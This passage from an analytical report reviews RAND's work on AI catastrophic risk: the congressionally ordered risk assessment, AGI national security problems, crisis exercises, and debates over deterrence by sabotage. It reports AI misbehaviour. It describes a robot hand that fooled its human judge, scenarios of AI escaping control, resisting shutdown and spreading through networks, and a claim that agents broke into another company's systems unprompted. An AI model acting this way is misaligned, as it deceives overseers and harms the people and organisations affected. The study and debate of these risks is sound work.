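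But Nevo named no model, product or success rate in the interview, and a "potentially concerning" product could be anything from a fragment of DNA to a working toxin. He also didn't say how close "getting closer" was. He may well have relied on evaluations that RAND has good reason not to publish in detail. Until outsiders can examine the evidence, his statement deserves some weight as the judgment of someone who has seen the results, but less than a published experiment with a stated method. Lee and colleagues' agents, which often made mistakes on simple tasks, suggest that AI's abilities are more modest.

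AI companies have started to treat agents' use of biological tools as a separate risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on 31 July 2026, focuses on tools that help with biological design or experimental planning, particularly when agents use them. It mostly leaves out tools for harmless classification or quality control.

RAND's advice has moved from measuring the risk to reducing it. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), published in May, presents the proceedings of a workshop RAND held with the organization Helena, where participants drew up possible countermeasures and identified who would have to carry them out. In August, a RAND report proposed nine measures, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). They include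 protecting biological tools and datasets, making it harder to get the materials for a weapon, and preparing public health services well enough to make an attack look less worthwhile. The last two would also work against an attacker who didn't use a chatbot, so governments have reason to adopt them whether chatbots give attackers a 1.4-times uplift or none. Restricting tools and datasets is harder to justify without better evidence, because the researchers who would lose access are often the ones developing vaccines and treatments.

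## Artificial intelligence in the global catastrophic risk assessment ordered by Congress

RAND chose to study stolen model weights and biological misuse, and gifts helped pay for that work. Congress, by contrast, ordered a study in 2022 through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could set back human civilization or end it. The department gave the job to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, the federally funded research and development center that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, came out in late October 2024 and has a chapter on AI.

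### What Congress asked for

The Act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as one "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction. The Code's examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. Homeland Security's science directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) added AI by name when they commissioned the assessment from RAND.

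The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA had to coordinate the assessment with senior officials from the White House, the Pentagon, NASA and more than a dozen other bodies. Their first report to four congressional committees was due within a year, by 23 December 2023, with another every ten years. Among other things, it had to contain:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately;
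- the same estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible";
- a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- a forecast of whether the risk would change significantly within ten years, and why.

The Act also required the department to add a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe to each of the government's interagency operational plans, and to test the strategy in an exercise. RAND's assessment, meant as the groundwork for all this, appeared ten months after the deadline for the first report.

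### Where the law came from

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. John Cornyn and Maggie Hassan, one from each party, joined them in August. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs approved the bill by voice vote, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The bill put no duties on private companies, which probably made it easier to support.

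To justify the bill, the committee cited the National Intelligence Council and the Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes reports on catastrophic risks. The committee mentioned the abuse of AI as one potential emerging risk. It didn't credit any effective altruist group with the idea, but committee reports rarely name the people who lobbied for a bill, so this is weak evidence about who did.

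The movement's influence on the vocabulary is easier to trace. Willis and colleagues credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with starting a wave of academic research on existential risk. Bostrom founded the Oxford institute where Allan Dafoe wrote his research agenda. Congress used the term more narrowly than Bostrom, who also counted anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. An unbreakable worldwide dictatorship, one of Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe, would be an existential risk by Bostrom's definition but not under the Act.

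RAND's team also drew on Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two founders of effective altruism, and on an earlier paper by RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in which he argued that preventing human extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction is very unlikely. Willis and colleagues weighed this against the objection that focusing on remote catastrophes draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They wanted a method that people on both sides could accept.

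The original bill would have had the president set up an interagency committee within 90 days, with a presidential representative as one of its two chairs. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) contained the same committee. The final law moved the task from the White House to Homeland Security and FEMA, and dropped the Director of National Intelligence from the list of officials to consult. FEMA mostly plans for and responds to disasters, an approach that suits supervolcanoes better than AI.

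### How RAND judged the six hazards

Willis and colleagues reviewed the unclassified literature on each hazard and did no experiments. They asked how each hazard could lead to catastrophe, how likely that was, how good the evidence was, and whether the risk would change over the next decade. They considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as control over one's surroundings. A hazard that killed few people but stopped governments from working could therefore still count as a catastrophe, which matters for AI because people could lose control of their institutions without anybody dying.

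| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 300 m object: every 100,000 years; 3 km object: every 10 million years | Craters and astronomical observation | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; global effects less certain | Constant |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood | Rising |
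| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

In the assessment, "deep uncertainty" is a technical term meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to give its outcomes, or how to value them. Robert Lempert, who co-wrote the assessment, had published this definition with two colleagues years earlier.

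Willis and colleagues gave two main reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. The evidence for several hazards is too thin, and the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them by numbers "would submerge more information than it would reveal." They also warned that low confidence in an account of a risk doesn't make the risk improbable.

The assessment team considered formal methods of collecting expert judgments, but thought these would fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. Sella Nevo's and Christopher Mouton's teams at RAND had been more willing to turn expert opinion into scores, which at least give readers something specific to dispute.

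The Act asked for expert estimates. It allowed exceptions where an estimate wasn't feasible or credible, but only for individual threats, not for the total risk over 30 years. RAND's account of its tasks leaves out the total, although it was the first item on Congress's list. It may have been sensible not to produce one.

### Asteroids and AI compared

Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact because they can count asteroids and study craters from past impacts. A 3-kilometer object hits Earth about once every 10 million years, so the chance of one hitting in any 30-year period is about 1 in 330,000. For a 300-meter object, which could devastate a country, the chance is about 1 in 3,300. The estimated intervals between impacts are uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

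Scientists can also calculate the consequences of an impact. An object 50 meters across releases about as much energy as 10 megatons of TNT, and one about 60 meters across would probably kill tens of thousands of people if it hit near a medium-sized American city. Better observation also reduces the risk. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometer that could hit Earth, and none of them is a threat for at least a century. Comets are harder to detect in advance, but their impacts are less than 1 percent as likely as asteroid impacts.

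Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, the AI chapter quotes surveys. In 2022, the median answer among 559 machine learning researchers was a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. A 2016 survey gave the same figure, and a similar one in 2019 gave 2 percent. A separate group of 80 people, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent. Willis and colleagues treat these figures as a record of what people in the field believe, not as RAND's own estimate.

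The nuclear chapter lists estimates from experts alongside those of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The experts gave an 8 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 4 percent. For human extinction from nuclear war, the figures were 0.55 and 0.074 percent. The AI chapter has no estimates from superforecasters, and many of its 80 respondents had a background in studying existential risk, so it doesn't show whether good forecasters outside that field are as worried.

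Because the assessment doesn't compare the numbers, an official who reads "deeply uncertain" in one row and precise intervals in another may take "deeply uncertain" to mean "probably small", the mistake the assessment warns against. Even if the 5 percent figure for 2050 were a hundred times too high, AI catastrophe would still be more than 150 times as likely as the impact of a 3-kilometer asteroid over a similar period. That calculation is crude and relies on a poor source, and if RAND had printed it, the 5 percent figure would have seemed more reliable than it is.

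The assessment lists the risk from AI as "increasing" in its table of trends, but the text beside the table concludes that the uncertainty is too large to determine any change with confidence.

### AI as an amplifier

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop worked on the AI part of the assessment. It defines AI as computer systems that perform tasks at or near the level of human capability. It also quotes a broader definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, that covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output. Both definitions cover much more than the executive order's reporting rule. One of the chapter's examples is a 2012 fault in trading software, arguably not AI, that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. Kalra and Lathrop acknowledge that AI's variety makes it difficult to generalize about its risks.

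The assessment's central claim is that AI differs from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid hits the ground and a pathogen makes people ill, but AI makes existing dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". This can happen when someone uses AI to deliberately cause a catastrophe, or when AI influences important systems in ways that conflict with what people want.

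The second way draws heavily on AI safety research. An AI system learns to maximize a score, and the score rarely captures everything its designers intended. In an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a robot hand trained to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, because this made the person judging it think it had grabbed the ball. Systems can also fail when the world differs from their training data, and the people relying on them may not notice the errors or be able to correct them.

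RAND considers an unintended launch by a badly designed system the least likely way for AI to cause nuclear war. Two much more likely dangers are that AI wrongly indicates an enemy attack is under way and a leader retaliates, and that a government trusts its sensors and AI to find all of an enemy's missiles and gambles on striking first. A person still makes the decision in both of these cases, so officials can reduce the risk by keeping humans in control and not trusting AI too much.

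The chapter is weaker on pandemics. Its main example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules. Those molecules were potential chemical weapons, which can't spread from person to person. The chapter then cites Mouton's RAND research for a conversation in which a chatbot suggested a cover story for obtaining a dangerous agent and a way to spread a toxin. It leaves out that study's main result, that chatbots made no measurable difference to the attack plans, though it notes that knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon.

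One of the chapter's few judgments of likelihood is that AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans already are, a likelihood that "seems high as it is". This is hard to reconcile with the climate assessment, which gives warming above 4°C a probability of less than 1 percent and doesn't treat 2°C as a global catastrophe.

### The possibility of a takeover

Treating AI as an amplifier works least well for loss of control. If a capable system pursued its own goals and people couldn't stop it, AI would be the cause of any resulting catastrophe, whatever means it used. It could be the cause without having any physical effect of its own, just as a dictator can cause a catastrophe by giving orders.

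Writing for RAND, Kalra and Lathrop discuss the fear that AI could become more capable than people, seek power and resources, and resist control. They call the likelihood of this over a century unknowable, but find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They write that even if people lost control of such a system, it is unclear how a catastrophe would follow, and they describe accounts of how one could happen as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

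The chapter's support for its 30-year judgment is weak. It cites two works, one about whether AI could be conscious and one questioning whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly. A system wouldn't need to be conscious to do great harm, and gradual progress could still produce a dangerous system within 30 years. It is fair to ask for evidence, because the scenarios Kalra and Lathrop had read were mostly theoretical. But a lack of evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe isn't evidence that it won't, and the same chapter says nobody can reliably estimate the probability of one.

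The assessment's final chapter gives the idea more weight. It describes when AGI might threaten people as a matter of "serious debate" and suggests research on AI safety to reduce the danger of an AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. RAND later conducted a separate study of whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Advice for officials

The five main recommendations apply to all the hazards, and none mentions AI. RAND advises governments to use comprehensive risk assessments, fund research, write plans where the evidence is good enough, cooperate internationally, and adapt their planning to uncertainty that research can't remove.

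In the AI chapter and a table of possible measures, RAND advises developers to build safe and secure systems. It advises operators to assess the risks of each use, monitor systems after release, and be able to change or withdraw them. It also says people should keep control of decisions in dangerous areas, especially nuclear weapons. The chapter mentions limits on who can obtain specialized AI hardware, which resemble Luke Muehlhauser's proposal to track chips. The table also lists a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist. This is unusual in a report for Homeland Security, though RAND presents it as an option, not a recommendation.

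For response and recovery, the table entry for AI is "not applicable", because nobody knows what form an AI catastrophe would take. This contradicts RAND's own argument that AI mainly makes pandemics and nuclear war more likely, since vaccines, food stockpiles and evacuation plans would then be responses to AI risk as well. According to the final chapter, resilience and civil defense would help against many, and possibly all, of the hazards. Including that point in the AI chapter would have helped FEMA, whose work is largely response.

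### What a government client changed

Congress and Homeland Security chose the subject of this assessment, so Senator Cruz's complaint about donors shaping RAND's advice doesn't apply to it. The request came from outside Open Philanthropy's circle of grantees, but the assessment's sources are less independent, since much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk comes from people connected with that circle.

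The commission required RAND to cover six very different hazards, so the assessment summarized what others had written. The projects RAND paid for with gifts and its own income each studied one narrow question and produced new evidence, which the assessment did not try to do.

The assessment and RAND's AI security research overlapped little. The acknowledgments thank Matheny for advice, and Nevo, Jeff Alstott and Greg McKelvey for introductions to other scholars. The AI chapter names malicious users as one of the two main routes to catastrophe, but it doesn't discuss the theft of model weights, even though it appeared five months after Nevo's report.

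RAND's government-sponsored researchers also expected less of AI. A 2024 study from the same homeland security center predicted that AI would "very likely" still be narrow, meaning limited to particular kinds of task, at the end of a ten-year period, according to NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024). By September 2026, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* was featuring a paper on American strategy for superintelligence, with an introduction stating that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible. Two years of progress explain some of the difference, but Dafoe was already writing about superhuman systems in 2018, so the earlier caution also reflects who did the research and what their client needed.

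### After publication

Homeland Security published the assessment in late October 2024 (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). RAND promoted it in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) a few days before the presidential election. The assessment's AI chapter described Biden's executive order as a step toward safe AI. President Trump revoked that order less than three months after the assessment was published.

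The Act remained in force after the change of administration, because only Congress can repeal it. A copy of the U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* checked in May 2026 still assigned the assessment to Homeland Security and FEMA. Both agencies therefore still had to turn the assessment into plans for civilians, but the code doesn't show whether either has done so.

The law's timetable may matter more for AI than the change of president, because the next report isn't due until December 2033. Ten years is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, whose risk RAND expects to stay constant, but it is a long time to rely on a 2024 judgment about AI. RAND recommended that governments keep reassessing these risks, and the Act doesn't stop Homeland Security from doing so sooner.

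## Artificial general intelligence as a national security problem

In October 2024, RAND's assessment for Homeland Security found "no compelling evidence" that AI could surpass people and seek power within 30 years. Another RAND group, the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, was already studying how the US government should respond if AGI appears. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd had launched it in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, they don't predict when or whether AGI will arrive. They treat it as a credible possibility because, if RAND dismissed that possibility and was wrong, the country would have no ideas ready.

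In February 2025, Mitre and Predd published a paper on five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would create for national security. A month later Mitre, who ran RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division before Matan Chorev, summarized it for a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in testimony with the same title, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

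### The five problems

AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", one that decides a conflict before the other side can respond. Mitre's example is a cyber capability that finds and exploits weaknesses so well that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. Such an attack would be less decisive than the term "wonder weapon" suggests, because the enemy would still have its missiles. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) gives a better example, a hypothetical missile defense that could cancel out an adversary's nuclear deterrent. A country with a wonder weapon might be tempted to use it, and a country that thought a rival was about to get one might attack first.

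The second problem is a systemic shift in power, which would happen more slowly as many armed forces adopt AGI and some use it better than others. Mitre expects this to change basic features of military competition, such as whether hiding is easier than finding, whether precise weapons beat numerous ones, and whether centralized command works better than decentralized command. If AI made it much easier to detect submarines in sensor data, for example, countries that depend on hiding them would lose much of their security even if no one had invented a new weapon.

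AGI might also let people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, among which Mitre includes damaging malware. He describes AGI as a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. He accepts that knowing how to build a weapon isn't the same as building one, but argues that other technologies are making weapons easier to build and that AI agents may carry out some of the tasks themselves. His claim is about future systems, since RAND's 2024 experiment found no measurable uplift from the chatbots of 2023.

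AGI might also become an actor in its own right. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its developer's control, operates across the internet and resists attempts to switch it off.

The last problem, instability, could arise even without AGI. Countries and companies are racing to build it, and leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's progress. A government that wrongly concluded its rival was months from a decisive advantage might build up its forces or attack. Mitre compares this to Cold War fears of miscalculation.

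### Where the problems came from

The idea of AI as an independent actor owes the most to safety researchers. Mitre, in discussing systems that resist being turned off, cites July 2023 Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who now works on AI safety. Allan Dafoe had made much the same argument in his 2018 research agenda. Bengio also wrote directly for security officials in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, an essay for the Aspen Strategy Group. He said human-level AI was likely if current trends continued, so RAND was not the officials' only source for this concern.

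The concern about nonexperts came from people who worked on AI safety and biosecurity, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and RAND's own experiments had already made it familiar to officials.

The idea of systemic shifts comes from the study of military innovation. Mitre relies on *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, which found that adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. This conflicts with the list's concern about wonder weapons. If such a weapon is likely, a lead of a few months could be decisive, but if Horowitz's finding holds for AGI, a country could come second and still gain more from it.

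The idea of wonder weapons draws on AI safety research and Cold War nuclear strategy. Safety researchers took the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" from Nick Bostrom, who used it for a lead large enough to let one group dominate the world. Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys all of an enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. RAND's strategists were among the first to argue that deterrence depends on forces that can survive such an attack.

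Instability comes mostly from this tradition, which RAND had applied to AI before Dafoe's agenda appeared. In May and June 2017, RAND held workshops for experts in nuclear security and AI. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn wrote the resulting report, which Dafoe cites. According to Government Executive (2018), it concluded that AI could help one country find another's nuclear weapons, and that the second country might respond by building more nuclear weapons or even striking first.

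Mitre's testimony doesn't cover Dafoe's concern about unbreakable dictatorships, since none of its five problems involves a government using AGI against its own citizens. The omission is understandable in advice to a committee that oversees the Pentagon, but senators who relied only on the list would miss this danger.

### How solving one problem can worsen another

Some Americans have called for a government effort to build AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Mitre said in a RAND interview that this makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, but that it might push China to race as well and make the world less stable. Others want a moratorium until developers are certain they can control these systems. Mitre said this would deal with an AI that escapes, but that China or another country could move ahead in the meantime and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

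The risks in both examples depend on what China does. A moratorium that China joined and both sides could verify would carry much less of the risk Mitre describes, so his objection applies mainly to one country stopping alone. A Manhattan Project would do less to destabilize relations if China was already racing as fast as it could.

Mitre concluded that a sensible strategy has to consider all five problems and "not over-optimize for any one". He wrote for both technologists and national security officials. He thought the technologists who warned about powerful models were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security officials didn't know where the technology was going.

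His advice to the government in Mitre's spoken testimony had three parts:

- learn what the technology can do now, since private companies rather than the government are developing it;
- let military operators experiment with it on suitable computers and networks;
- write plans for contingencies, such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead.

An official who doubts that AGI is near could accept all three of Mitre's steps. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) takes a similar approach. It compares six possible national strategies and ends with "no-regret" steps that would be useful under a range of them. This is a practical way to get agreement, but it postpones the choice that Mitre's two examples present, which is how fast the United States should go. Mitre's second step, giving more people access to powerful models, would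 help the armed forces adopt them but would also increase the number of people who could misuse or steal one.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025, RAND's Predd and Chorev advise leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, to plan for events that could force decisions on them this decade, possibly during the current presidential term.

### Rehearsing a crisis

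RAND's *Day After* exercises put officials and analysts through such events. The method comes from RAND's earlier work on nuclear crises, in which players faced a disaster and then considered what they should have done to prepare. The AGI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The exercises are set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the level of AI varies by scenario, so not all of them take place after AGI has arrived.

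*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, the players learn that the attack was carried out by uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories.

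The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilize quickly to prevent further action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time, so the best response to a hostile state would be nearly the worst response to an escaped AI. The exercise thus gave a specific example of the trade-offs Mitre had warned about.

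The players also wanted to know which systems they could shut down without shutting down everything, and doubted that the government could shut systems down selectively. They asked for people who could analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and noted that most such people work for private companies. They identified some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

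These findings come from only 50 participants across the four runs, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of government participants, and nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues mostly report the groups' views together, which makes it hard to see whether experienced officials reacted differently.

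The exercise's design also produced some of the results. The players badly wanted to identify the attacker partly because the researchers had withheld that information. Every run assumed a rogue AI, so the exercise can't show how likely one is, and Smith and colleagues don't claim it does. It is most useful for finding gaps in the government's plans, and a few informed players may be enough for that.

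In the same month, RAND published *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on another scenario, Two Moonshots, in which a simulated National Security Advisor again led players through a crisis. By then the exercises had become a large program, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

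Gifts and operating income paid for the exercises. Smith and colleagues name eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. The list is clearer than the 2024 report on model weights, which thanked unnamed "RAND supporters", and it shows that people worried about catastrophic AI risk helped pay for the study of a rogue AI.

### War and cooperation with China

Mitre's fifth problem was that the race could cause a war. In 2025 he and three colleagues, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and Lily Hoak, examined that danger more closely in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They concluded that AI probably won't cause the next big war, as RAND's newsletter reported. They considered six ways it might:

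- a country that gains a large military or economic advantage sees an opportunity for aggression;
- a country that fears a rival is about to gain one attacks to prevent it;
- AI reduces the human and material cost of war, so leaders are more willing to fight;
- AI disrupts an economy or society, and its leaders look for an enemy abroad to distract the public;
- AI takes military action that nobody intended;
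- AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

Burdette and colleagues think past restraints on leaders still apply. Leaders usually try to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises limit the damage from mistakes.

The argument is fairly strong for the lower cost of war and for leaders who want a distraction, since most countries with these temptations don't start major wars. It is weaker for preventive attack. Nuclear deterrence is one of the main restraints, and a true wonder weapon would be dangerous because it might remove that restraint. The reassurance therefore depends on such a weapon being unlikely, or at least on leaders believing it is. Mitre can hold both positions because he lists instability as something to plan for, not as a forecast.

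RAND's August 2025 paper examines where the United States and China would have reasons to cooperate on the five problems. The authors find incentives only to cooperate on nonexperts with weapons and on artificial entities, since neither government wants an AI that nobody controls or terrorists with a new pathogen, and neither can deal with these dangers alone. They expect competition and cooperation over systemic shifts and instability. Wonder weapons are the only problem where they also see an incentive for conflict.

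They don't expect cooperation to happen by itself. Chinese officials believe the United States is trying to contain their country, and American officials see China as their main security challenge. They cite as a precedent a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They suggest building on it by discussing how to keep AI-enabled systems from causing accidental escalation. The precedent is modest, as they acknowledge. Neither government gave up anything it wanted, whereas restraint on wonder weapons would mean giving up what might be a decisive advantage.

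A shared danger also isn't always enough to make countries cooperate. Both countries would want to stop an escaped AI, but a country that reported an escape early would reveal that its laboratories had failed and perhaps how advanced its models were. The Robot Insurgency players faced a similar problem because they couldn't cooperate with China until they knew it wasn't the attacker.

RAND has since studied when cooperation in the AGI race would make sense. One report uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. What rivals should do depends largely on what each side prefers. Promises to slow down won't hold if each side would rather race regardless of what the other does. If each would rather be careful as long as the other is too, the main obstacle is trust, and reliable ways to check compliance could be enough. Dafoe's account of a race is consistent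 with either case.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) argued that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it, and if relations between rival powers are stable enough for anyone to build a world where people have that control. Each condition depends on the other. The first is close to what safety researchers had been asking for. Geist, one of the co-authors, had also co-written the 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war.

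### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, a few weeks after Mitre and Predd's paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people in nearly every field. The dangers it lists overlap heavily with RAND's and include decisive weapons, terrorists using AI, and loss of control.

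"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments keep dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips from spreading, stay competitive, and deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. The paper calls the deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any country that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by secretly degrading a training run or physically destroying data centers.

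*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a summary in TIME of the case made by Hendrycks and his co-authors, gives the main reason a rival might go that far. Powerful AI might automate AI research, and the first country to have it could then pull further ahead. They also believed the world was already moving toward such a standoff, so MAIM is partly a prediction of what governments will do and partly advice on how to manage the standoff.

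Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues objected in an early commentary to using the threat of attacks on a rival's AI projects as a deterrent, and Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a campaign to destroy a country's AI industry, but weaker against secret sabotage of one training run, which would be a much smaller operation. Secret sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent, because a country can't easily advertise a method that works only while the other side doesn't know about it.

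Mazarr also doubts that either government would know when to act. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI progress has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, and intelligence about a rival's laboratories would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues wrote that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

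The threat might even speed up the race, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then block the attack. This objection assumes that superintelligence would arrive suddenly and be immediately decisive, which Mazarr thinks unlikely. It works as a criticism of MAIM on MAIM's own terms, but it doesn't describe the world he expects.

His most fundamental objection is that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each superpower knew that if it attacked first, enough of the enemy's weapons would survive to destroy it in return. MAIM instead relies on the threat of striking first. RAND's strategists had developed this argument about nuclear weapons decades earlier, and he applied it to a safety researcher's proposal that borrowed the language of deterrence.

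Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather the best possible intelligence on AI progress elsewhere, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and above all make its AI industry and its society hard to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the same Cold War history to reach a similar position. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack doesn't have to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. They want the AI industry to have the same resilience, which would also avoid slowing American progress.

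The disagreement depends mainly on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress in some fields well ahead of others, and years of delay before scientific discoveries become military power. In that case, no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He says neither American nor Chinese leaders seemed to expect such a moment, though he concedes that a sudden breakthrough could change this. But his essay doesn't answer the best argument that progress could suddenly accelerate, which is that AI research could be automated. If that argument is right, a rival's fear of falling permanently behind would be reasonable, and promises of restraint would count for much less.

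Resilience also has a drawback that Mazarr doesn't fully address. He suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, but also wants transparency, reassurance and better knowledge of what China is doing. The United States and China can't check facilities that they hide from each other. Dispersal also creates more sites to guard, whereas RAND's security levels recommend keeping copies of model weights in only a few places. Still, a country that is confident it can survive an attack has less reason to panic about what it can't see. On balance, RAND's approach looks safer because its errors would leave time to correct them, whereas a mistaken attack under MAIM could start a war.

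RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned essays from specialists outside RAND for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The contributors include James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states go to war when both sides would do better to bargain, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Horowitz, whose book is the source of Mitre's second problem, was one of the series editors.

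### Which officials heard it

Mitre testified on 25 March 2025 before the cybersecurity subcommittee led by Senators Mike Rounds and Jacky Rosen. He suggested that the Pentagon use the five problems to check whether its next National Defense Strategy dealt adequately with AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reported on the hearing the next day, leading with the possibility of unforeseen weapons.

On 10 June he presented the paper in a speaker series run for the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon program that supports military planners. He warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He, Predd and Jeff Alstott were also listed on the program for an event at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

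Officials took a more active part in the exercises. Smith and colleagues invited participants from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community. The current officials who played included political appointees, civil servants and military officers, some of whom made or carried out policy at their agencies. The report doesn't name them. There is no clear public evidence that any agency wrote a plan because of an exercise or that the Pentagon used the five problems as Mitre proposed.

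## Extinction and loss of control, the risks without a human attacker

Most of RAND's AI security research assumes that a person will do the damage. RAND's security levels describe the people who might steal a model, and its red-team experiment measured how much a chatbot helps people plan an attack. But an AI could also escape its developer's control without a human attacker, which was one of the five problems Jim Mitre described to senators. RAND published several studies of that danger in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

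### Intent, capability and a baseline

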